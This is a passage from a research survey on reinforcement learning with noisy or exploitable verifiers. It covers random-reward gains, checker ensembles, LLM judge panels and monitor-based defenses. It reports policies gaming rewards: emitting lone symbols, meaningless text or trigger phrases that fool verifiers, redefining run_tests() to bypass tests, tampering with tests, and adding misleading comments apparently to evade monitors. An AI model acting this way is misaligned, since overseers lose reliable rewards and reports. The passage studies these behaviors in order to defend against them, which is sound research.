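Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained mistakes. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. The forward correction didn't consistently help here either, and GPT-OSS-120B did clearly worse with it than without it.

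### Gains from random rewards

The answer keys that Zhu and Kang cleaned came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 13.8 with rewards for format alone, 24.1 with the incorrect keys and 29.1 with true rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

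Random rewards give every response the same expected advantage, so Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping. Clipping usually limits the increase in a token's probability to 20% per update, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. It may therefore favor habits that the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often reasons by writing code, which is associated with higher accuracy on MATH-500. Interconnects reports that the share of responses using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

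Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped update was at least 17 times as large as the change clipping made to it. That calculation alone doesn't settle the matter, because random pushes partly cancel. Their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a bias 17 times smaller could catch up after about 300 steps. The paper's training results are better evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

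A second explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the evidence, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

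Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the model's strength. A version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from a stronger model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, though training later broke down. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but may also have seen the test, showed no comparable gain. Contamination alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gain. But Chen and colleagues say the distilled Llama's base and teacher models had also seen MATH-500, so this comparison can't show that gains occur without contamination.

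Their mathematical argument is weaker. They measure the advantage that correct responses lose when rewards are random. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which shrinks as n approaches G. But this is also the total advantage that the correct responses would get from a perfect verifier, so random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The formula may therefore explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve.

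In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested random rewards on synthetic problems, which a model can't have memorized. They used two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after developers began adding more task-focused data. Both versions learned from identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier version had written the responses, the average gain was 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

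The gains depend heavily on luck, which the averages don't show. In the condition with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. The prompt matters too. When Mao and colleagues trained a slightly later version on strings of random tokens, its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% with an instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23% without the instruction.

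### Noise studies on Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, of which 44 used a Qwen model. If true rewards produce a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards produce 21.4, a verifier with no information appears to preserve 74% of the gain. The verifier contributed only the remaining 7.7 points.

Each explanation calls for a different precaution. If clipping causes the gains, researchers can't directly compare noise tolerance between studies with different clipping limits. If contamination causes them, results on MATH-500 are weak evidence of learning, and researchers need problems that are newer than the model, or synthetic ones like the decimal sums of Egashira and colleagues. If the strength of the model matters most, the tolerance may be real but may not carry over to weaker models. Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, which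 fits this last explanation.

A run with a J of zero is a useful control because its rewards are random. Rad and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and Plesner and colleagues all included one, and none of these runs kept a large gain. Random rewards alone therefore can't explain the tolerance that the same studies found at higher values of J. All three studies used general Qwen models, whereas the gain of 21.4 points came from a Qwen model with extra mathematical training.

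Extra pre-training on mathematics may matter more than the model family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math was pre-trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. When the researchers further pre-trained a Llama model on mathematics, it responded to reinforcement learning much more like Qwen.

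## Can combining checkers remove exploitable errors?

A trainer with two imperfect checkers can reward a response only if both accept it, or reward it if either one does. Requiring both to accept lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, and requiring only one does the reverse. Combining checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. The average overlap in their mistakes before training can be a poor predictor of the benefit, because training moves the policy toward incorrect responses that both checkers accept.

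### Two checkers with 5% error rates

Suppose each checker errs in a share e of cases, and φ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both err on the same case is

e² + φ · e(1 − e)

If two checkers each have a 5% error rate, both are wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent and about 2.6% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. When both must accept an answer, a false positive requires both to be wrong, but either one can cause a false negative.

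| Reward a response if | FPR, independent errors | FNR, independent errors | FPR, correlation 0.5 | FNR, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts it (no second checker) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both accept it | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| Either accepts it | 9.75% | 0.25% | 7.4% | 2.6% |

A second checker helps on hard prompts, where false positives do most of their damage, even though J is 0.90 in every row. If 2% of the policy's responses are correct, a single checker rewards about 2.6 wrong responses for every correct one. Requiring both checkers to agree cuts that to 0.14 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.4 if the correlation is 0.5.

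If three checkers each have false positive and false negative rates of 5% and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers both rates to about 0.7%. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate can be anywhere from 2.6% to 7.4%, depending on how often all three err together. The vote can therefore be less accurate than a single checker.

### Where both checkers fail

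Correlation is an average over the responses the policy currently writes. Suppose each checker accepts 5% of wrong responses, and both accept the same 0.25%. We would expect this much overlap by chance, so the measured correlation is zero. But the 0.25% could consist entirely of empty responses, which both checkers always accept.

In the replicator model described earlier, such a trigger gains on correct answers at a rate equal to the difference between their acceptance rates. This difference is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 with one checker and 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975 with two, because a correct answer must then pass both. If 20% of the policy's responses are correct, empty responses start out 100 times rarer than correct ones. They catch up after about 92 time units with one checker and 47 with two. Requiring agreement therefore removes 95% of the false positives here, but lets the shared trigger catch up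 in about half the time. This comparison covers only the shared trigger. With a single checker, the policy could also exploit mistakes that the other would have caught.

How often an exploit earns reward depends on how often each checker accepts that kind of response. If both checkers must accept, the exploit earns reward at most as often as the stricter checker accepts it, and if either one is enough, at least as often as the more lenient checker does. So when both must accept, a checker that always rejects "Certainly" without a right answer prevents such responses from earning reward, however inaccurate it is on other responses.

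Comparing two checkers can also help a trainer find exploits before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing a verifier (feeding it many unusual inputs) and inspecting the cases where a permissive version and a stricter one disagree. In the paper's controlled tests, search and simple reinforcement learning produced behavior that exploited verifier bugs, with high reward and low correctness, on mathematics, tool calls and code. However, comparing verdicts doesn't reveal wrong responses that both versions accept.

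### Panels of language models

Researchers first tried ensembles with learned reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues scored responses conservatively, for example by taking the lowest score from any model in the ensemble, which is equivalent to requiring all the models to agree. This reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their reinforcement learning runs. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

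Judges from different developers overlap a great deal too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the same formula that Xin applied to groups of rollouts, the panel was worth

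9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although finding the best judge requires correct labels. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 items, 9.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

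Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9, and changing the wording of the prompt had almost no effect. Some items are ambiguous even to people, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. These were classification tasks, so the correlation may differ for judges that compare an answer with a reference.

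Kohli also tested whether combining the votes differently would help. One method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and another gives more accurate judges more weight. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

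*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. The method treats each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden influences, such as length or style, that affect many judges at once. It estimates both from the correlations between judges, without any correct labels. With 11 to 20 small models as judges, one of its two versions gave the best result on 11 of 12 datasets. Its largest reduction in error over majority voting was 26.8%, but on that dataset it reduced error by only about 8% compared with the best alternative. On one set of human preferences, one version of CARE was the most accurate method tested and the other was the least accurate.

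The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they made different comparisons. Kohli measured how far each method fell short of independent voting, while Zhao and colleagues measured improvement over other ways of combining the same judges. Kohli also didn't test CARE itself, and small judges may share more of the stylistic biases that a statistical method can remove.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on answers that contain only a trigger, such as an opening phrase or a punctuation mark. Majority voting accepted the six triggers between 44% and 67% of the time. CARE reduced this to zero for two of them but still accepted the other four between 37% and 50% of the time. By the earlier calculation, a trigger that works half the time could spread until the policy earns reward on half of its responses.

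CARE must also identify which hidden influence is quality. By default, it selects the one behind the strongest variation shared by the judges, although a small set of human ratings can be used instead. If a policy used an exploit in many of its responses, the exploit could become the strongest shared influence, and CARE might misidentify it as quality. Nobody has tested this because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, neither study trained a policy.

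### Rules first, then a model

Most combinations of checkers used for mathematics are designed to reduce false negatives. A rule-based checker grades every response, and a language model regrades only the ones it rejects, as in TinyV. A response earns reward if either checker accepts it, so the policy can exploit false positives from either one.

Huang and colleagues tested this design. The rule-based checkers they audited had near-perfect precision in mathematics but rejected many correct answers. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged 86% to 93% in mathematics and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems, using Hugging Face's Math-Verify as the rule-based checker and adding different models as a fallback.

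| Fallback model | Precision on DeepscaleR | Recall on DeepscaleR | AIME 2024 after training | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | 99.5% | 93.5% | 15.3% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 98.6% | 96.8% | 20.4% | 57.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 98.3% | 97.3% | 17.8% | 55.6% |
| General-Verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 18.4% | 57.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 21.7% | – |

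The untrained fallback raised the benchmark average by 2.3 points over rules alone and increased training time by 25.7%. Longer training with rules alone didn't close the gap. The same small model would have been a poor verifier by itself, since its recall on these problems was 77%. Its reasoning sometimes led to the wrong verdict on simple answers that the rules matched easily.

The benefit was larger where the rules rejected more correct answers. On a set of general science questions, the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers. The policy trained with rules alone scored 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and the one trained with General-Verifier as the fallback scored 45.0%.

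### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

To improve the fallback, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 of its own gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. On responses that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. When used to train a policy, however, it did worse than the original model. At around step 450, the training reward surged while the oracle reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of meaningless text, which the rules rejected but the fine-tuned model then accepted.

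The best checkpoint from this run was slightly better than training with rules alone, so a trainer who stopped early would have missed only the expected improvement. The damage was greater on two other datasets. On the science questions, even the best checkpoint scored 35.9%, below the policy's 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues then measured how often 13 kinds of fake answer fooled each verifier. Symbols such as "{" fooled the fine-tuned model 29.5% of the time and the original 23.6%. Meaningless text fooled the fine-tuned model less often than the original (10.6% compared with 20.8%), yet the policy exploited that too. These averages are too low to explain the surge in reward. Training should discourage a fake answer that works 30% of the time once the policy earns reward on more than 30% of its responses, so the policy had probably found particular strings that worked much more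 often.

The policy trained with the original model as its verifier didn't exploit that model's similar weaknesses either. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to do so, but they did only one run per verifier, so the result could also be due to chance. General-Verifier caused no such failure here either, but when Li, Wu and Liu trained a much smaller policy against it, all five runs collapsed.

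The xVerify models, which give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, resisted nearly all the fake answers. The main attacks fooled xVerify-3B at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the fallback, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the AIME 2024 score ended the run at its peak. They argue that reasoning before the verdict gives an attacker more text to influence. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify was just as resistant, so size doesn't explain the difference. Training data might, since xVerify differs from the other verifiers in more than its output format.

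A checker that resists exploits also doesn't necessarily improve the policy much. Gupta and Joshi report that a separate study found xVerify far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

### Occasional access to a correct verifier

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Egashira and colleagues tested the most direct defense on their planted errors in decimal arithmetic by replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals.

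When the correct verifier was used once every ten steps, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The run that had collapsed still did so, but more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the correct verifier every other step. A wrong response containing the trigger earns reward in 90% of steps under the first schedule and 50% under the second. This fits the earlier runs, in which the policy ignored "python" when it worked only half the time.

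In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger after the rescue but learned to solve the problem as well. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so all advantages were zero in the steps it scored, and the policy learned only from the steps with the correct verifier. Once the trigger had spread, a run with a correct verifier every ten steps therefore got useful feedback from as little as a tenth of its rollouts, which explains the delay. Keeping the trigger is harmless when it is a word like "Certainly", but it would matter if the trigger itself were undesirable, such as flattering the judge.

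Moya and colleagues propose a correction that needs only audits of individual responses, so a trainer can use it with correct verdicts for some responses but not for whole steps. They tested it in contextual bandits, simple problems in which one decision doesn't affect the next.

### Retraining a judge on known triggers

If a trainer knows which responses fool a judge, retraining the judge to reject them takes less work than finding a correct verifier. Li, Wu and Liu tried this after eight of their 20 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning the judge on strings found by a search reduced the average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses.

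A new search still found other strings that fooled the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. At those rates, the strings would be most dangerous on problems that the policy seldom solves. Gupta and Joshi also describe a judge that researchers retrained on solutions cut off partway and labeled incorrect. It accepted opening phrases and single symbols only 0.1% of the time, but the researchers didn't test it in training.

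Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that it also matters which errors a repair removes. They advise auditors to check whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model repeats across prompts.

Some shortcuts can be caught with a more precise check. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, renaming the trains before applying the model's rule made answers that only listed labels fail, while real rules still passed. When this check supplied the reward, the gap between scores with and without renaming stayed near zero. The check works because it tests a property that every real solution must have, but it doesn't protect against other errors, and each new task needs its own version.

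Changing when the trainer consults a weak checker can also limit the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the weak checker was a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Policies exploited this model when it supplied the reward, but not when the trainer consulted it only for groups in which every response had failed. Such groups contain no correct answer for an exploit to displace. The method doesn't stop the main verifier from accepting wrong final answers.

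### Penalizing or discarding flagged responses

A trainer can also keep the same verifier and add a monitor that looks for cheating. When the monitor flags a response, the trainer can subtract a penalty from its reward or leave it out of the update, which is called screening. *Steering RL Training* compared penalties with screening on a single exploit. Qwen3-4B had to solve LeetCode problems, and the verifier called a function named run_tests(). The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

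Before training, the model wrote such functions in only 0.09% of responses. In every run without a defense, it began to exploit the loophole within about 100 steps, and by the end of training it did so in 79% of responses. A monitor that was always right almost eliminated the exploitation. The exploit rate ended near zero with a penalty and at 0.9% with screening, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some exploitation remained with screening because correct programs that also replaced the tests still earned reward, which continued to reinforce replacing them.

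Imperfect monitors showed a larger difference between the methods. Across all monitors, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four runs with screening but only one with a penalty. A short calculation shows why. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, the penalty is L, and the monitor flags a share m of exploits and a share g of all other responses. The average rewards are then

exploit: 1 − mL
correct: 1 − gL
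ordinary mistake: −gL

The exploit earns less than an ordinary mistake if

L > 1/(m − g)

Here m − g is the monitor's own Youden index. The researchers set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, so L was 1, which is only just enough even for a perfect monitor. A monitor that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response needs a penalty above 1.25, and one that is right 70% of the time needs one above 2.5. With 90% accuracy and a penalty of 1, a rare exploit still earns more than the average response when the policy solves fewer than 20% of the problems. One of the three runs with this monitor and a penalty learned the exploit, and *Steering RL Training* attributes this to the penalty being too small.

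Under screening, an exploit that the monitor misses earns the full reward, and one that it catches has no effect on training. Training therefore still reinforces the exploit on average unless the monitor catches every case. Screening slows the exploit's growth, but a large enough penalty for caught exploits can reverse it.

When the monitor wrongly flags a response, a penalty does more harm than screening. At similar monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening scored about 2.3 points higher on programming than those trained with penalties, probably because a penalty can discourage sound code that the monitor wrongly flagged. But screening can give the exploits that the monitor misses more influence on the update. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the responses, and the few exploits it missed dominated the much smaller update.

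A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it prevented exploits. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, but it kept the exploit rate at zero when used with a penalty. The artificial monitor with 90% accuracy allowed an average exploit rate of 15%. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. With a penalty, it also gave some protection, but programming performance clearly fell.

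Gupta and Joshi report a related result for the test-editing exploit that Wu and Tang studied. Wu and Tang identified a pattern in the model's activations associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it strongly. Phi-4-mini's tampering rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

A policy can also learn to evade the monitor. In the *Steering RL Training* runs where the policy learned the exploit, monitor accuracy had fallen by about 16 points by the end of training, while it changed little in the other runs. In one run, the policy wrote unusually long responses, on which the judge was less accurate. In another, it added more comments to its code, including misleading ones, and these were more common in the exploits that the probe missed. Three runs per setting were too few to establish whether the policy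 learned these behaviors because they helped it evade the monitor.
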